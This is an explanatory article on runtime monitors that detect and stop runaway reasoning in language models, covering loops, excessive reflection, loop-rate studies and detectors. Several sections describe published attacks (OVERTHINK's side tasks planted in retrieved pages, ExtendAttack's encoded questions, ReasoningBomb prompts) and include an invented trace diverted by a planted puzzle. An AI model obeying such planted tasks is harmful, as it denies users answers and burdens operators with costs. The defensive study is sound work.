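# Runtime monitoring of reasoning traces to stop runaway generation

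## How reasoning runs away, and what a monitor does about it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few hundred words to the length of a novel, and it tends to improve answers to hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. Sometimes, though, the model repeats itself, goes over the same doubts in new words, or pursues a task the user never set, and it continues until the software running it cuts it off. One response is runtime monitoring, in which a separate program inspects the trace while the model generates it, computes a few quantities (such as how closely the latest passage resembles earlier ones), and stops generation when they look abnormal.

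### Why a trace may never end

Language models produce text in tokens, which are often short words and sometimes fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. At each step the model takes the user's question and everything it has generated so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. A reasoning model's vocabulary includes an end-of-thinking token, and when the software picks it, the reasoning trace closes and the final answer begins. Nothing else in this procedure closes the trace, because the procedure doesn't check whether the model has solved the problem or limit how many tokens it generates.

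If pᵢ is the probability of the end-of-thinking token at step i, the chance that a trace is still open after n tokens is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With a constant probability of one in a thousand, practically every trace would close within 10,000 tokens, but at one in a million, 99 in 100 would still be running. Training raises the probability when an answer is ready, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum, and a trace can settle into a kind of text that keeps the probability near zero for as long as it continues.

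Operators therefore impose a token budget, a fixed limit on how many tokens the model may generate for one request. The trace and the answer usually share this budget, so a trace that uses all of it leaves no room for an answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) use the term overflow for cases where the output reaches the limit of B tokens and all B belong to the trace.

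A token budget guarantees that generation stops eventually, but it does little to reduce the tokens generated after the reasoning goes wrong. A limit low enough to prevent them would also cut off long reasoning that was about to succeed. The limit is often a guess. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small reasoning variants of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), that never ended their reasoning on some prompts. These variants had no published recommended limit, so the evaluators used 32,000 tokens, which they describe as generous but arbitrary.

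### Three forms of runaway generation

Runaway generation is reasoning that keeps using tokens without getting closer to answering the user. It takes three forms, which the invented traces below illustrate with one easy question: if a train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:20, how long is the journey?

In a verbatim loop, the same words recur again and again:

> From 14:50 to 17:20 is 2 hours 30 minutes. Let me check that once more. From 14:50 to 17:20 is 2 hours 30 minutes. Let me check…

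*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual understanding, includes a real example from a GLM-4.1V-Thinking trace about a video of someone laying shapes on a table. After two or three sensible sentences, the trace repeats endlessly, in nearly identical wording, that the person places another triangle next to the circle.

In excessive reflection, the model keeps reconsidering the same points in fresh words:

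> That makes two and a half hours. But the stations might lie in different time zones. The question mentions none, so two and a half hours. Then again, the clocks could have gone forward that day. Unlikely in the afternoon. Still, is the arrival time local? If there were a border on the route…

No sentence here repeats an earlier one, and any one of the doubts might be worth considering. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define useful reflection as a bounded series of corrections that contributes to the solution and ends in a definite answer. They call reflection excessive when it continues after progress has stopped, returning to similar issues and adding little new information. This distinction is fairly easy to apply to a complete trace. Halfway through, however, a model that is stuck and a model that is one step from a proof can produce very similar paragraphs,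 which is the main reason excessive reflection is harder to catch than a loop.

In diversion, the model works on a task other than the user's. Suppose that the timetable came from a web page, and that someone had planted a seating puzzle in the page:

> The page also contains a seating puzzle, so I will work through that first. If Anna sits beside Boris, Carla must take an end seat. Try the left end. Then Dmitri sits next to Elena, which breaks the second rule. Try the right end…

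This trace may not repeat anything, and its puzzle-solving may be perfectly good. A monitor can detect the fault only by comparing the trace with the question about the train.

These forms overlap. A planted puzzle can end in a verbatim loop, and excessive reflection often does, for reasons explained below. Some researchers still count them separately. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) has a separate column, "endless", for runs that exhausted the budget while the model was still correcting itself and had not become stuck repeating the same text.

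A runaway is spontaneous when an ordinary request triggers it and induced when someone has crafted the input to cause it. Loops and excessive reflection arise both ways, while diversion is usually induced. A monitor that reads only the trace cannot always distinguish spontaneous from induced cases, but the distinction mostly doesn't affect the decision to stop generation. It matters more for estimating how many cases to expect.

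### How often it happens unprovoked

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison across models and introduces a test set named LoopBench. It has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven task types. Three types are high-precision arithmetic: square roots by the digit-by-digit method, long division, and Newton's iteration for roots. The other four require recursive reasoning: the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers, path planning on a grid with hidden obstacles, and logical paradoxes. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the problems, and the researchers kept only those that need a long derivation, typically more than 100 steps. Each problem also comes with an instruction to write out every step.

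Duan and colleagues counted two kinds of verbatim loop. A numerical loop is a block of digits that repeats for more than 500 tokens. No problem in the set requires more than 500 digits, so a longer stretch cannot be part of a correct answer. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that keeps recurring. The table gives the percentage of runs that contained a loop. The last column is for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

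| Model | Numerical | Statement | LoopBench total | AIME 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 10.4 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 5.4 | 27.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7 | 8.7 | 22.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 19.0 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 3.3 |
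| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

All the models loop on between 0 and 10% of AIME problems. The competition has only 30 problems, so that is zero to three looping runs per model, and the differences between models mean little. The 7B model that loops on 62% of LoopBench loops on only 7% of AIME, even though people consider AIME hard. This suggests that long, repetitive procedures provoke loops far more than difficulty does. LoopBench is a stress test, so its rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary traffic.

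Models with no reasoning training produce numerical loops about as often as reasoning models do, but hardly any statement loops. In the open-weight reasoning models, the rate of statement loops ranges from 4% to 45%. More random sampling lowers the rates, but numerical loops persist even at the most random setting that Duan and colleagues tried.

They find no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. However, *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) cites earlier work by Pipis and colleagues in which distilled students looped substantially more than their teacher, and Twist and colleagues saw overflow fall sharply from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 rows of the table partly reconcile the two findings on size. As the models grow, the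 total number of loops stays flat, but statement loops fall by more than half while numerical loops rise. Twist and colleagues worked on programming tasks, where long decimal expansions are rare, so they would have seen mainly the statement loops, which decrease with size.

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. In later measurements, on open-weight models and closer to everyday work, the rate ranges from below one in a thousand to above one in two. At the low end, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) sampled 45,000 responses to a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from two NVIDIA Nemotron reasoning models and one ordinary model, Llama-3.3-70B, with a limit of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 responses hit the limit, and 25 of those ended in exactly periodic text.

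Runaway generation is worse on code. Twist and colleagues ran seven open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks with a budget of 32,000 tokens. On short, self-contained functions, most models rarely overflowed the budget, although OpenReason-7B did so on 27.7% of tasks. On harder sets, several combinations of model and benchmark overflowed in more than half of all runs. Long programs were not the only cause, because several models also overflowed often on a task whose whole answer is a short input to a given function. Of all the overflowing traces, 94% contained a sustained loop, though for OLMo3-7B the share was 62%. These rates are probably higher than a deployed system would show, since the researchers always picked the most probable token, which favours loops. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), for example, 52% of failed AIME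 2025 traces from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model returned repeatedly to an already rejected step when generated with that setting, compared with 38% with random sampling.

Structured output also raises the risk of loops. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of generations when prompted for structured text and 0% when prompted for prose. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% and 7%, respectively.

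Agents, models that work through a task by calling tools, can run away by reflecting too much rather than by repeating themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that 153 of 776 agent runs on a banking benchmark, or 19.7%, ended in what its developers call a runaway loop. They found these cases by reading the traces afterwards. In the pattern they describe, the model has searched everywhere and found nothing, cannot confirm that nothing is there, and reopens a conclusion it had already settled. After a further stage of training, only one such run remained, and the average output per run fell from 35,173 tokens to 13,669. Training can therefore partly fix the problem, but that option is not available to an operator who runs somebody else's model.

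### From impasse to loop

Duan and colleagues also propose that statement loops begin with an impasse, when the model has no way forward on the problem and does not produce the end-of-thinking token. Sentences opening with "But", "Wait" or "Maybe" then pile up. The paper calls these openers high-entropy tokens, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations at that point. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping samples, both the density of such words and the attention they receive (the weight the model gives them when it computes the next token) peaked just before repetition began.

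At this stage the wording is still new, but the content has stopped moving. To show this, the researchers took the model's internal state for each sentence, sorted the states into 200 clusters and followed the path of the trace from cluster to cluster. The path began to cycle through the same few clusters before the text itself repeated. On this account excessive reflection is often the early phase of a verbatim loop, and a monitor sensitive to meaning could fire sooner than one that matches words. (Duan and colleagues go on to predict loops from the internal states themselves.)

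Once the words start to repeat, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops abruptly towards zero. Attention in these models concentrates on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent stretch. When the recent stretch consists of copies of one passage, the copies receive more and more weight, which makes another copy more likely. Numerical loops start without the impasse, because a long run of recurring decimals is enough to fill the recent text with repetition and trigger the same reinforcement.

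*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* describes the last step in terms of probability. Each repetition gives the model some chance of escaping, so the probability that it is still in the loop after many repetitions is the product of the chances of not escaping at each one, the same kind of product as for the end-of-thinking token. The measured chance of escape falls close to zero within a few repetitions, after which the model is very unlikely to escape within any realistic budget. After several full cycles of identical text, a monitor therefore has little reason to wait, because continuing uses more tokens with almost no prospect of an answer.

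The explanation of how reasoning runs away is less certain than the description of what a monitor does about it. The detailed analysis covers only two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, and the peak in attention that precedes loops may accompany the impasse without causing the loops.

### Runaways that someone provokes

Attackers have a motive to trigger runaway reasoning because reasoning is expensive and a short text can cause a lot of it. Three published attacks differ in what causes the extra reasoning.

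In *OVERTHINK* (2025, revised 2026), Kumar, Roh and colleagues plant text in material that an application retrieves for the user, such as web pages, documents or code repositories. The text contains a side task that looks harmless but takes a lot of reasoning. The number of reasoning tokens rose by factors of 13, 46 and 12 on three sets of questions, and by up to 17 for coding agents. The answer to the user's question stayed correct by design, since a user who gets a good answer has no reason to look further.

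*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) encodes part of the question itself, so the model has to decode the text before it can start. On a set of simple programming problems, this raised the average output of OpenAI's o3 model from 757 tokens to 1,928, with no loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also tried the side-task attack, and their results suggest that susceptibility varies a great deal from model to model. The attack failed almost completely on o3, raising output only from 757 tokens to 787. On QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, it roughly tripled the output for a harder set of programming problems and cut accuracy from 66.7% to 15.3%.

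In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that provoke very long reasoning without a planted task or an encoded question. Across the reasoning models they tested, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, these prompts drew an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries.

The side task is clearly diversion, but the other two are harder to classify. Decoding an obfuscated question is separate from what the user wanted to know, but it is necessary for answering. With ReasoningBomb, the prompt itself is the problem that draws out the long reasoning, so a trace can stay on the subject throughout. The attack is also designed to produce reasoning that resembles honest work on a complex problem rather than a mechanical loop. A monitor that looks for repetition or a change of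 subject therefore has less to detect.

### Who bears the cost

Runaway generation may leave the user without an answer, and somebody has to pay for the tokens. *RecurGuard* (Aziz and Kibria, 2026), a study of a runtime monitor, uses the security terms denial of service and denial of wallet for these harms, respectively. It also calls the first harm a liveness failure, and counts a run as one if the answer has fewer than five tokens or the output reaches the budget.

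The same attack can merely lengthen a run or keep it from finishing. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the side task left answers intact and only increased token use. When Aziz and Kibria reproduced the attack on three open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 86% and 100% of runs ended in liveness failure, and output grew 23- to 24-fold. The token budget probably explains part of the difference. The attacked runs of Qwen3-8B averaged 8,192 tokens and all failed, so 8,192 appears to be the token limit. With a higher limit, some runs might have finished the puzzle and returned to the question.

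Spontaneous runaways do the same damage. An overflowing trace scores zero on any test, which is why Twist and colleagues found that switching reasoning off could be competitive for models prone to overflow. A few runaways can also take up a disproportionate share of computation. In Chen's data, six runaway responses out of 15,000 from Llama-3.3-70B made up 60.2% of that model's total computation, as estimated by the sum of squared output lengths. Squaring roughly accounts for each new token having to attend to all the earlier ones. The last 11 requests of that model's run took 53.9% of its running time.

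Who pays for runaway reasoning depends on the contract. Customers who use a model through an API usually pay per token, including reasoning tokens. Aziz and Kibria put the mean cost of a query to Claude Opus 4.7 at about $0.40 when attacked and $0.0023 normally. At 10,000 queries a day, that would be about $4,000 instead of $23. They tried only three attacked queries on that model, so these figures indicate only a rough scale. Subscribers on a flat fee pay nothing extra, and the application or the model's provider absorbs the loss. Other users may have to wait longer. Liu and colleagues simulated a service in which 10% of requests were malicious and responses could reach 32,000 tokens. The malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else.

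The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts this under "Unbounded Consumption" in its list for language-model applications. Liu and colleagues summarise the category as excessive use of a model that leads to denial of service, degraded service or financial loss. Such use doesn't require harmful content in the prompt or the output, so filters built to catch harmful content tend to let these requests through.

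### The monitor's cycle

As a model generates a reasoning trace, a runtime monitor repeatedly separates out the newest chunk of text, scores it, applies a rule to the scores, and then either lets generation continue or stops it.

The chunk may be a sentence, a paragraph or a fixed number of words; Aziz and Kibria use 64. Scoring turns the chunk into one or more numbers. Some scores count repeated words. Others compare embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text so that similar texts have vectors pointing in similar directions. These scores can detect a point repeated in different words. The rule compares the scores with thresholds, which the designer chooses using a calibration set of example traces. Most rules also require abnormal scores to persist across chunks, because a single odd chunk is common in healthy reasoning. The monitor can stop the reasoning by cancelling the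 request or by inserting the end-of-thinking token, which makes the model answer from what it has already written. Early exit uses the same method to end reasoning because the answer seems settled, rather than because something seems to have gone wrong.

A monitor might split the looping trace about the train into chunks of 64 words and stop generation after three suspicious chunks in a row. If the model works out the answer in the first two chunks and begins to repeat itself at the start of the third, the third chunk passes because the repetition has little earlier text to match. The fourth, fifth and sixth chunks match earlier text, so the monitor stops the run at the end of the sixth, after 384 words, or about 500 tokens. Without the monitor, the model would have continued until it reached its token budget, perhaps 32,000.

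A monitor of this kind needs access to the reasoning trace. Open-weight models provide it, but commercial interfaces may return only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing. Aziz and Kibria received summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and empty blocks from Claude Opus 4.7. In such cases, only the provider can run the monitor.

Four measures describe how well a monitor works. The first is the detection rate, the share of runaway traces that the monitor stops. The second is the false positive rate, the share of ordinary traces that it stops. A monitor can have a low false positive rate per chunk and still be useless, because a rule that misfires on 1% of chunks, independently each time, would stop 63% of ordinary traces that are 100 chunks long. Rates below are per trace unless stated otherwise.

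Detection delay is the number of tokens generated between the start of the runaway and the alarm. In the train example, it is 256 words, or about 340 tokens. The start of a verbatim loop is easy to identify, but deciding where excessive reflection starts takes judgement. Because excessive reflection often precedes the repeated text, a monitor may even raise its alarm before the first repeated sentence. Delays from two studies are comparable only if both define the start in the same way.

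Amplification measures the size of the problem by dividing the number of tokens generated in a runaway or attacked run by the number generated in a normal one. Short normal answers inflate this ratio. Aziz and Kibria obtained a factor of 402 for Llama-3.1-8B, a model without a reasoning trace, because its normal answers were only 14 tokens long, and they discount the figure themselves. The token budget also caps the ratio, since no run can exceed it.

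The rarer runaways are, the lower a monitor's false positive rate has to be. In Chen's sample, where 31 of 45,000 responses were capped, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% would have stopped about 450 ordinary responses and caught at most 31 runaways. On the hardest programming tasks of Twist and colleagues, more than half the runs of some models overflowed. If the same monitor caught most of those overflows, nearly every run it stopped for those models would be a runaway.

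## Repetition in the text

Repetition is the simplest sign of runaway generation to compute, because a monitor needs only the trace. The detectors below differ mainly in how much the wording can change between copies of a passage before they fail to detect the repetition.

### Counting identical passages

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "The train leaves at noon" contains three 3-grams: "The train leaves", "train leaves at" and "leaves at noon". A program can move through a trace one word at a time and count how often each n-gram occurs. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) classifies a trace as looping if any 30-gram occurs at least 20 times, even if the copies aren't adjacent.

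In the looping trace about the train journey, each round is 15 words, so a 30-gram covers two rounds. Its 20th occurrence ends 19 × 15 + 30 = 315 words after the loop begins. For a round of L words, the delay is 19L + 30, so each word added to the round adds 19 words of delay. A round longer than about 1,500 tokens could not occur 20 times within the study's 30,000-token budget.

The researchers chose this strict rule after trying others. The table gives the percentage of traces that each rule flagged on AIME 2024 and 2025 problems when the models always picked the most probable token.

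| Model | 30-gram, 20 times | 30-gram, 60 times | 10-gram, 20 times | 10-gram, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 | 72 | 80 | 89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 | 41 | 58 | 74 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 | 22 | 47 | 64 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 | 27 | 59 | 84 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 | 9 | 37 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 3 | 16 | 49 |

The loosest repetition rule flagged 49% of QwQ-32B's traces, while the strict one flagged 4%. The researchers read traces that only the loosest rule had flagged and found that nearly all were ordinary work, such as a calculation that kept reusing the expression (33/(2√14))y. Using the loosest rule to stop generation would have cut off almost half of that model's traces for no good reason.

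### Which models loop, and why

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models, two OpenThinker3 models, QwQ-32B and two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

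Every model looped at low temperature, and within a family the larger models looped less. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from traces written by QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. The LoopBench totals showed no significant link with model size or distillation, perhaps because they include numerical loops.

Looping also varied with problem difficulty. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeatedly wrote that they would now produce it in plain text. Stopping this kind of loop loses little, since the answer is already in the trace.

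Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer traces than the teacher. A low count of repeated n-grams at high temperature is therefore weak evidence of efficient reasoning.

The paper attributes looping to errors in learning and describes two ways these errors could cause it. The researchers call one of them risk aversion. Suppose the training traces take the productive next step 70% of the time and go back to an earlier point 30% of the time. A student model that cannot distinguish the productive step from four other possible steps spreads the 70% evenly across all five, so each gets 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable single step, so a model that always takes the most probable step will keep going back.

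The other mechanism requires only small errors. If several steps are equally good, the student may slightly favor one of them, and it tends to favor the same one each time it returns to that point. In an artificial task, small models searched for a path through a star-shaped graph, and the model's top choice matched its choice on the previous visit 80% of the time. The researchers later retrained these models to correct a data-padding mistake. Some details changed, but they report that the main conclusions held.

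There is less evidence from real reasoning models. In one trace by OpenThinker3-1.5B, the researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with one of the student's. These results fit the risk-aversion account, but they come from a single trace.

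### Checks built into inference engines

vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine (software that runs a model and returns its output), has an option called repetition_detection that ends generation when the output repeats. It is off by default. The operator sets the minimum and maximum pattern length in tokens and the number of copies that triggers a stop.

The vLLM code checks only the end of the output. For each permitted pattern length, it compares the last tokens with those one pattern length earlier, two lengths earlier, and so on. If the operator sets the threshold at three copies, vLLM stops the train loop after 45 words instead of 315. The check takes almost no compute because most comparisons fail at the first token.

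However, a single changed token is enough to defeat the detector. It misses a loop that numbers its rounds ("Check 23", "Check 24") because no two rounds are identical, and it misses any loop whose rounds are longer than the largest permitted pattern. It can also stop text that isn't looping. The smallest pattern defaults to one token, so with a limit of three copies, three identical tokens in a row would end the request. A long number or a divider made of dashes could easily contain them.

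Other engines are less well equipped. LMDeploy, from the InternLM project, merged a stopping feature in March 2026. The feature, described in *support repetition ngram logits processor* (grimoire, 2026), edits the scores of candidate tokens and is meant to force a stop token once repeated n-grams pass a threshold. Its developer remarked that building it into the engine itself would be simpler and faster. SGLang and llama.cpp do not appear to have an equivalent option.

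Some users add a check outside the engine. *pi loop police*, an add-on for the coding agent Pi, rechecks the reasoning stream every 50 characters. It raises an alarm when the text ends in two adjacent copies of a block of at least 80 characters. It also stores the first 60 characters of each paragraph, ignoring list numbers, and raises an alarm when the same opening appears three times. This second test catches some loops whose wording changes later in the paragraph. It compares characters, so it misses reworded openings, although the documentation calls it semantic.

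### Compression ratio

General-purpose compressors such as zlib replace a string that has occurred before with a short reference that gives the distance back to the earlier occurrence and the number of characters to copy. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so repetitive text has a low ratio.

One round of the train loop is 72 characters long, including spaces. A hundred rounds make 7,200 characters, but zlib stores only the first round and about 28 copy instructions, each covering at most 258 characters. The result is roughly 140 bytes, a compression ratio of about 0.02. Ordinary English prose of that length usually has a ratio of around 0.4 or 0.5.

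Compression tolerates small changes, unlike a check for adjacent copies. If only a counter differs from round to round, zlib stores the new number and copies the rest. Compression also doesn't require choosing n.

The compression ratio should cover a fixed length of recent text, because healthy reasoning at the start of a trace can otherwise hide a loop at the end. Suppose healthy text compresses to 0.4 of its original size, repeated text compresses to almost nothing, and the alarm level is 0.2. If a loop starts after 20,000 characters of healthy reasoning, the ratio for the whole trace reaches 0.2 only after the loop has added another 20,000 characters. The ratio for the latest 4,000 characters reaches 0.2 after the loop has added about 2,000.

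Paraphrasing removes most of the repetition signal, because zlib can copy only strings that match exactly. For example, "Is the arrival time local?" and "Perhaps 17:20 refers to another time zone" express the same doubt but share almost no text that zlib could reuse.

Aziz and Kibria used compression as a baseline for their own monitor. It flagged all 100 runs diverted by a planted puzzle and 96% of the runs with an encoded question, but only 3% of the runs with a planted task that led to more varied text. The average compression ratio in that last group was 0.206, too high to trigger an alarm. They warn that the alarm threshold was a fallback value, so a better-chosen one might have caught more. But a threshold that triggers more easily would also produce more false alarms, and the baseline already flagged 27% of ordinary programming runs.

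### Recurrence in embedding space

To recognise a point made again in different words, a monitor can compare embeddings. Aziz and Kibria convert each 64-word chunk into a vector of 384 numbers with a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They then compute the cosine similarity between the current chunk and each earlier chunk in a window of up to 20. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The recurrence rate is

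RRₜ = (number of earlier chunks in the window with similarity to chunk t above 0.70) ÷ (number of earlier chunks in the window).

The signal counts as abnormal when the rate exceeds 0.20.

For example, a chunk might have five predecessors, with similarities of 0.82, 0.75, 0.71, 0.40 and 0.35. Three of the five are above 0.70, so the rate is 3/5 = 0.6, well over the alarm level. How far a similarity is above or below 0.70 doesn't affect the rate, but if the 0.71 had been 0.69, the rate would have been 0.4.

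The same alarm level is much easier to exceed early in a trace. With three earlier chunks, one similar chunk is enough (1/3 ≈ 0.33). With a full window of 20, it takes five, because four give exactly 0.20, which does not exceed the level. A model that restates the question in its first chunk and returns to it in its fourth can therefore look abnormal for a moment, which is one reason to wait for several abnormal chunks in a row.

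The window also limits how long a cycle the signal can detect. Suppose a model keeps repeating an argument that spans five chunks, or 320 words, and the five chunks don't resemble one another. Each chunk then matches only every fifth chunk before it, so the rate never rises above 0.20, however long the cycle continues. In practice, chunks on one subject often do resemble one another, which raises the rate. But a monitor that relies on this resemblance can't distinguish repeating an argument from staying on the subject.

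Used alone, the recurrence rate caught all 100 runs diverted by the planted puzzle, with a false positive rate of 4.7%. This is only indirect evidence of how well it detects excessive reflection on the user's own question, where the chunks may differ more in meaning.

### Cost and delay compared

The next table gives each detector's delay on some idealised runaways, in words from the start of the first copy. The short loop is the 15-word one about the train. The long passage has 192 words, which is exactly three chunks. Each chunk resembles its own later copies but not the other two chunks. The delays assume that at least 20 chunks of healthy, unrelated reasoning came first, and that the compression monitor uses the 4,000-character window and 0.2 alarm level from the example above. They also assume that a single crossing of the alarm level is enough; requiring three abnormal chunks in a row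 would add at least two chunks to the recurrence figures.

| Detector | Short loop | Long passage, identical copies | Long passage, reworded each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-gram, 20 times | 315 | 3,678 | no alarm |
| Three back-to-back copies | 45 | 576 | no alarm |
| Compression ratio | about 430 | about 610 | usually no alarm |
| Recurrence rate | 384 | 1,024 | 1,024, if similarity stays above 0.70 |

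Exact matching takes very little compute. An n-gram counter updates one tally per word, and compressing 4,000 characters takes a fraction of a millisecond. How soon exact matching detects repetition depends on how many copies the rule requires. The strict 30-gram rule requires 20, and by then a long repeated passage has used thousands of tokens.

Even an exact match that needs only three copies can come late, because the reasoning may have stopped progressing well before any sentence recurred. The internal states that Duan and colleagues examined suggest this. Embeddings can be used to detect some of that earlier circling. A second model has to run on every chunk, but this encoder is tiny compared with the reasoning model, so it adds little computation. It is harder to fit the encoder into a serving system that streams many traces at once.

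### Ordinary work that repeats itself

Some tasks call for repetition. In code, test cases, import lines and branches of a conditional often differ only by a name or a number. Tables repeat their column structure in every row. A proof by cases may repeat the same argument for remainders 0 to 6 on division by 7, changing little apart from the digit. A model also repeats itself when it re-derives a result to check it.

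Proofs by cases and re-checking can set off different detectors. A proof by cases rarely contains 20 copies of a 30-gram, because the changing digit breaks the match, but it compresses well and its chunks have similar embeddings. The recurrence rate tolerates rewording, so it catches reworded loops but also counts seven different cases as one case repeated seven times. Re-checking is a risk mainly for rules that need very few copies. A model that copies out an 80-character equation twice in a row would set off the add-on for Pi, although it might be about to correct a sign.

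Some coding tools switch off their loop detector inside code blocks. This avoids many false alarms, but it also removes protection where it may be needed most, since *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* found that structured output can make loops more likely. A less drastic adjustment would be to require more copies or a longer repeated pattern before flagging a loop in code.

### Penalties change the text instead of stopping it

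Inference engines have long offered repetition penalties, which people sometimes confuse with monitoring. A penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already occurred, making the model less likely to choose them again. vLLM has three: a presence penalty, which applies once a token has appeared in the output; a frequency penalty, which grows with the number of appearances; and a repetition penalty, which also covers tokens from the prompt. All three act on every request from the start, whether or not anything is wrong, whereas a monitor does not change the text until it raises an alarm.

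A penalty can be too weak to stop a loop and still harm normal text. A presence penalty of 1.2 divides the odds of a used token, relative to an unused one, by e^1.2, or about 3.3. If a looping model gives the next repeated token a probability of 99%, and the remaining 1% belongs to unused tokens, the penalty lowers the 99% only to about 97%. The same penalty also discourages the model from reusing variable names in a proof. In *Gemma4*, a forum post about loops in the reasoning of Google's Gemma 4 under llama.cpp, a user gives this concern about quality as the reason for not raising the penalty.

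A more selective penalty, DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), targets repeated sequences instead of single tokens. AlpinDale (2024), in *[Frontend][Misc] Don't Repeat Yourself (DRY) Sampling*, proposed adding it to vLLM, but the pull request closed without being merged. DRY still alters what the model writes, and it can make the model reword a loop so that an exact-match monitor no longer detects it.

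*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explains the code of financial software in batches, using ordinary generation without a reasoning trace. Between 75% and 80% of batch runs developed loops, and processing time rose from 28 minutes to between 40 and 160 minutes. A presence penalty of 1.2 stopped the loops in lists of business rules, but not those that repeated a method name or the closing lines of a diagram, perhaps because correct output there has to reuse the same few tokens.

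Beam search and further training on pairs of good and looping outputs also worked on all three patterns. Beam search, which develops several candidate continuations in parallel, needed a setting that ends the search once enough candidates are complete. Without that setting, 60% of runs still repeated. The further training took 15 to 18 GPU-hours per pattern.

Customers of a hosted model may have none of these controls. In the OpenAI developer forum post *Model endless repeating the same statement*, a user of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reports costly repetition on three hosting services and is considering a lower token limit. Customers can run any of the text-based detectors above without the host's help if the service streams the reasoning and lets them cancel requests.

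## Length and growth of the trace

A monitor can count tokens without reading them, which takes almost no computation and works even when the model rewords its loop. Length is also the only property of hidden reasoning that a customer can usually learn, though too late to act on it. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with the response. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a streamed response from Claude includes the number only in one of its last events. A customer who cannot see the reasoning therefore has to set a limit in the request and rely on the provider to enforce it.

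### Four ways to set a limit

The simplest rule is a fixed cap, such as 8,000 tokens. It needs no data, but nothing ties the number to the operator's own traffic. A percentile rule takes the limit from past traces. Aziz and Kibria used the 99th percentile of ordinary outputs, which should flag about 1% of similar traffic. They also tried a z-score rule, which measures how far a length lies above the average:

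z = (length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation.

The rule flags any output with z above 3. Output lengths tend to have a long upper tail, because a few hard questions take far more reasoning than the rest. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, is therefore a more realistic model than a normal distribution, under which the rule would flag about 0.13% of ordinary outputs.

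Suppose the median trace length is 1,000 tokens and the natural logarithm of the length has a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of ordinary traces then have between 370 and 2,700 tokens. The mean is 1,649 tokens and the standard deviation is 2,161, so a trace reaches a z-score of 3 at about 8,130 tokens. About 1.8% of ordinary traces are longer than that, 13 times the share expected under a normal distribution. Computing the z-score from the logarithms raises the limit to about 20,100 tokens and lowers the share above it to the expected 0.13%.

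Runaways in the calibration set distort both rules. If 2% of the calibration traces ran to a budget of 32,000 tokens, the 99th percentile would be 32,000, and the percentile rule would never stop a trace early. The z-score limit would roughly double, to 16,500.

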